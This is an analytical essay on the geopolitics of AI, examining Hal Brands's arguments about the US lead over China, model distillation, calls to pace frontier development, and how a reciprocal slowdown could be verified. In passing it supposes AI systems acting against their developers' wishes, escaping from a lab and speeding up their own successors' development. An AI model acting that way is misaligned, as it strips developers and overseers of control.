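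### Could the United States keep its lead?

Mark Leonard, who directs the European Council on Foreign Relations, makes a more basic objection in the book's second-to-last chapter. He writes that "AI will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage", and that the deeper contest is over which idea of the human being gets built into the century's digital systems. If AI is commodified, meaning that many sellers offer it at about the same quality, little American advantage will remain to support stability.

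Alnajar thinks Brands never really answers this. Brands's introduction treats Leonard's chapter only as a scenario about a break between America and its allies. His conclusion says that first movers are "eventually overtaken", but he applies that to the leads of America's rivals, not to the American lead his argument depends on. This is a serious gap, because if leads erode, Brands has to explain either why America's would last or what would keep the peace after it ended.

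Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, describes one way a lead in AI could erode. Adversaries can extract the logic of the publicly released models that the Pentagon's systems are built on, without breaking into those systems. They can do this through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The copy costs much less than the original research, and export controls on chips don't directly prevent distillation.

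Leonard's argument is stronger for models than for the resources that support them. OpenAI's paper on AI and international security distinguishes the ways that AI spreads from the resources that determine who can keep up. If two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies to search for software flaws or direct drones. Brands could therefore concede that models will become commodities and argue that America's advantage lies in computing power and allied industry. That would be easier to defend than the claim that America will keep a permanent lead in models.

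America's allies may be the weak point in its competition with China. Brands told AEI that only scale can match China, which means pooling the supply chains and defense industries of friendly countries. He had visited South Korea just after an American immigration raid in Georgia that Koreans saw as a national humiliation. The South Korean government was then defending an unpopular promise to invest $350 billion in the United States. Brands worried that Trump might damage such relationships by renegotiating them too aggressively.

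Another chapter in the volume, *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that any power hoping to turn an AI lead into geopolitical dominance will face formidable obstacles, including its dependence on outside resources and the difficulty of putting AI to use.

### Could a growing American lead provoke China?

If peaking powers gamble when their chances shrink, a growing American lead in AI could be one reason for China to gamble. This is an inference from Brands's theory and shouldn't count as his own view. There is also little evidence to test it with. CNAS (2026), which examined US-China rivalry in a world where AGI is imminent or already exists, describes its method as "informed speculation".

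Suppose first that the lead is growing and Chinese leaders believe it will last. Each year they wait, a war over Taiwan becomes harder to win. If American missiles and drones near the island already reflected the lead, an attack would look hopeless and deterrence would work as Brands expects. But a lead in models takes time to become a lead in weapons. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks that the American armed forces must get through. Until they do, Chinese leaders could see their chances shrinking and still think they would win, a position similar to that of Japan's leaders in 1941.

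A narrowing American lead in AI is less likely to provoke Beijing. Chinese leaders who expect to catch up in five years have a good reason to wait, though China's shrinking workforce might still hurry them. The pressure to act would shift to Washington, where some officials might want to use the lead before it disappeared or sabotage Chinese labs to preserve it. Brands's worry would apply later, when China had caught up and might attack because it expected to win.

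The most realistic case may be that one side leads but nobody knows by how much. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of AI and crisis decisions, found that gaps in intelligence about an adversary's algorithms made escalation more likely, but only once states were already fighting below the nuclear level. So uncertainty might not start a war over Taiwan, but it could make a small clash there harder to contain. Schneider's players are a reason for more caution, because they answered an open question about a new weapon in the way that suited them. Chinese leaders could do the same and decide that the gap is small enough to risk a war.

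The growing, durable lead that Brands wants is therefore the most provocative of the three, at least until the weapons are in place. He gave no direct answer to this problem in the AEI interview, and Alnajar reports none from the book. His account of the late Cold War contains a partial answer, because he credits Reagan with combining military strength and reassurance. For AI, that could mean getting weapons to the region early and convincing Beijing that Washington won't use its lead to disable China's nuclear forces.

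China may not need such reassurance yet. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on official Chinese thinking, the country's experts don't see a profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that applying AI matters as much as having the best model. If China's leaders agree, the American lead isn't yet giving them a reason to gamble. Brands's book can't settle the question because, as Alnajar points out, it has no Chinese contributors.

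## Can the United States slow AI down without losing its lead over China?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed similar views, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article for China's state-run Global Times.

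Amodei's list of dangers includes cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. He had written about such dangers before and built models anyway, partly because he thought that holding back might leave AI to authoritarian powers. He changed his mind about speed within a few months, in part because AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer. The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, refers to a call to pace "automated AI development", in which AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors. If each generation helps to build the next one sooner, people have less time to find out what a model can do before a stronger one replaces it.

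The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). The historian Niall Ferguson thought the public had panicked. In *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), he called the sudden enthusiasm for pacing AI development a "nonrational decision" and took the near-universal agreement as a bad sign.

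Ferguson also quotes the main steps in Amodei's plan. The leading labs would admit outside "embedded evaluators", companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards, and democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible." Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) adds principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI self-improvement.

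Officials in Washington mostly objected to stopping AI development entirely. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8. A week later House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Amodei asked for less than a full stop, and he expects progress to still seem fast. How much of its lead a country loses by slowing down depends on how much it slows and for how long.

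### Brands's condition

Brands addressed this question in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (September 16, 2026). According to AEI's summary of the column, if the United States is considering pausing or pacing the frontier, it also "needs to get serious about ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint." Brands treats that restraint as a requirement, whereas Amodei wants coordination with authoritarian governments as far as it proves possible.

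The effect of a slowdown on the American lead depends on whether China slows down too. Suppose, for illustration, that American labs are twelve months ahead of Chinese labs when both work at full speed. If only the Americans drop to half speed, the lead is gone in two years. If both drop to half speed, Chinese labs need two years instead of one to reach the point where American labs are today, so the American lead doubles in calendar time.

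In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib expects Beijing to refuse any deal on the pace of AI development that would put China permanently in second place. He therefore wants Washington to be ready to throttle China's AI development, and to use that threat to secure a mutual deal.

Chip controls are the most obvious way to slow Chinese AI. Brands worried in 2025 that Trump would trade them away for soybean purchases. A Chinese promise to slow down AI would be worth far more than those purchases. But if Washington threatens tighter controls to get a deal, Beijing will expect looser ones in return for signing it, and loosening them would remove some of the pressure that Brands values.

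The threat could also backfire, as pressure on Japan did in Brands and Beckley's account of 1941. A deal that kept China in second place, backed by a threat to its chip supply, would look to Beijing much like the future that a peaking power fears. Letting China narrow the gap would make a deal easier to sign, but the United States would give up part of the lead that Brands wants to protect.

Chinese commentators already suspect the motive for a slowdown. The experts Qi interviewed said that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop both aim to contain China and preserve American dominance. Qi says Amodei's letter is meant to protect the American lead. Qi's article appeared in the Global Times, which usually follows the official line, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to think than of what its leaders privately believe. Still, telling Americans in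 a column that they can slow down and stay ahead will not reassure anyone in Beijing.

### How would either side know?

A deal to slow AI down depends on each government's ability to catch the other breaking it. Data centers are the easiest thing to watch. They are large, take a long time to build and use enormous amounts of electricity, so satellites can find them and analysts can roughly estimate their computing power. Export licenses also leave records of who bought the chips, and the November rule on remote access should produce more records about Chinese companies that rent them abroad.

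From orbit, though, a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside could learn more, but they would also see trade secrets and perhaps military work. They might also miss progress that needs no new hardware, such as a lab learning to train the same model with half the calculations. Tests of finished models would eventually reveal this progress, unless the lab kept its best model to itself.

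This complicates Amodei's speed limits on self-improvement. If AI systems are speeding up research on their successors, that is probably the most important thing to limit, but among the hardest for outsiders to detect. A cap on the computing power used in any one training run would be easier to check but would leave much of the danger in place.

Some arms control agreements have been easier to verify than others. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent about thirteen years at the gates of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, checking what came out. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding the largest germ-weapons program in history. AI research resembles the second case more closely, because laboratories can do forbidden work with the same equipment they use for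 permitted work. Embedded evaluators would be something like the inspectors at Votkinsk, but Washington wouldn't learn anything about China by placing American evaluators in American companies. Beijing would have to let in outsiders too, or American intelligence would have to find another way to learn what Chinese laboratories were doing.

A large lead makes the problem more manageable. In the invented example of a twelve-month lead, suppose both countries agree to half speed but China secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a month on the United States every month. If American intelligence needs six months to notice, the lead shrinks to nine months, and Washington can still respond from ahead. A three-month lead would be gone by then. So Brands's claim that America can slow down safely is more plausible while the lead is large, and Washington would do better to negotiate early.

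China has no such lead to protect it against cheating. If the Americans cheated for six months, China would be fifteen months behind instead of twelve, so it has reason to demand stricter checks than the United States needs, even though its government is the more secretive of the two. If AI begins to speed up its own development, six months of undetected cheating could gain a country much more than three months of ordinary progress, and the American lead would then offer the least protection when a slowdown mattered most.

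### The case against slowing down

Marc Thiessen, a Washington Post columnist and another AEI fellow, argued in September that any slowdown gives Beijing the advantage. Leavy (2026) argued much the same in UnHerd, in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and praised Trump's instincts on the race. Two months before Amodei's essay, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) had rejected negotiated limits altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They say the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in AI because it could amplify a state's power. The more power a government could gain from AI, the more it would gain by cheating on those limits.

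The difficulty of verifying a slowdown helps this camp more than any other. If Washington can't tell whether Chinese labs have slowed, it has to plan as though they haven't. But the camp's objection to "any slowdown" is too sweeping. If American labs slowed by 10 percent and Chinese labs not at all, a twelve-month lead would last ten years. This assumes that both countries would otherwise progress at the same steady rate, which isn't guaranteed, but a small slowdown still carries very different risks from a long pause.

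*America First*, an essay on Substack, raises the opposite possibility, that the United States could slow down alone. Its premise is that only one country can produce a frontier model. The United States needs to coordinate with China only if China might otherwise overtake it, and China won't overtake it soon if it can't build such models. If Chinese labs also depend heavily on distilling American models, they would have less to learn from when American labs slowed, and might slow down too without an agreement.

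This avoids the need to check a promise, but Washington would still need to know how much Chinese labs can do on their own, which is hard to judge while they have American models to copy. A company that has followed closely for years may be unable to lead, or may follow only because it is cheaper. If Washington guessed wrong, it would find out only after China had caught up, so Brands has good reason to want more to rely on than Chinese weakness.

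### If speed is the greater danger

Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, argued in Fortune that accelerating AI is a greater threat than losing to China. The developer that pushes furthest is also likely to be the first to build a system it can't control, and a lead over China wouldn't protect the United States from an accident at one of its own labs. If Hyams is right, the United States has reason to slow its labs whatever China does, and it could start before anyone has worked out how to check whether China is slowing down too.

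The United States still couldn't ignore China for long. A system that escaped from a Chinese lab could harm Americans too, and if the Chinese reached the same level two years later with weaker precautions, the American slowdown would have delayed the danger by only two years. That time would be valuable if researchers used it to find better ways of controlling AI. But Leicht and Singer (2026) give a reason for doubt in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, pointing out that most institutions, including governments, already can't keep up with AI.

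Brands made his clearest remarks about runaway AI in his 2025 interview with Pethokoukis, where he discussed the danger that crises and autonomous weapons could drag states into war. A historian of the Cold War has useful things to say about that danger. Whether engineers can control a system more capable than they are is a separate question, and the history of deterrence is little help in answering it.

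His insistence on reciprocity makes most sense if falling behind China is at least as dangerous as losing control of AI. Someone who thinks a loss of control is likely and irreversible should accept some risk to the lead to avoid it, while someone who thinks it is remote should be reluctant to give up even a month of that lead. This disagreement probably matters more than any about Beijing's intentions, and evidence about China can't settle it.

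There is also a practical objection to focusing the debate on the extreme danger. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a discussion with Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan, discusses whether existential fears are overshadowing immediate threats. Slowing progress on the next model would do little to stop criminals who use existing models to break into hospital computer systems. Better safeguards and faster software repairs would help more, and the United States could adopt both without losing its lead.

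### What Trump and Xi agreed

Scott Singer, who also wrote about cooperation in Foreign Policy that September, argued that limited cooperation needs neither trust nor a grand bargain. This largely avoids the problem of checking what the other side is doing, because some kinds of cooperation are worthwhile even when the other side is cheating on everything else. If an AI system got loose in a Chinese network, for instance, Beijing would want foreign companies to block it, and those companies would want the warning. Neither government would need to know how fast the other's labs were working. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argue in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about.

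The official talks have followed this smaller agenda. Trump and Xi met in May 2026. The Center for American Progress described an AI dialogue, led on the American side by Bessent, as a follow-up to that summit and preparation for Xi's visit to the United States in late September, though one report at the time denied that the AI discussion would take place. By mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the September summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

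The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

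None of these measures would slow AI down, and the military pledge would be hard to check even if both governments wrote it down, because foreign satellites can't show whether an officer weighs a machine's advice or approves whatever it recommends. The incident channel is more modest but more likely to work, since each government can see whether the other answers.

The summary of Brands's November 20 column on the AEI website begins, "Don't let the ridiculous summit in Shenzhen fool you," and describes an era of unrelenting competition and "vicious great-power proxy wars" from Ukraine to the Red Sea. His complaint is about those wars, so it shouldn't be read as a judgment of the AI talks. But if competition is that unrelenting, the Chinese restraint he set as a condition in September will be very hard to obtain, and presidents would probably have to negotiate it at summits much like the one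 in Shenzhen.

### Did Brands change his mind?

In the August 2025 column, Brands agreed with Trump that the race to dominate AI could become the most consequential contest of the century, and he objected to giving up American advantages voluntarily. The September condition fits both that column and his argument in *Geopolitics of AI* that stability rests on American advantage, because a slowdown that China matched would leave that advantage in place.

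In 2025 Brands treated Chinese progress mainly as a reason for the United States to keep competing. By September 2026 he also thought Washington should try to secure Chinese restraint, but he did not go as far as Amodei's view that the pace of AI development itself has become too dangerous.

On November 16, Brands published *How the US Can Survive the AI Danger Zone*. Its title reuses the name that he and Beckley gave in 2022 to the years up to 2030. The danger in their book comes from leaders who fear that their country's time is running out, while the danger Amodei describes comes from AI systems that may improve faster than people can make them safe. A reciprocal slowdown would reduce the danger from AI systems, but it could make the danger from fearful leaders worse if it also held China in second place through the late 2020s.
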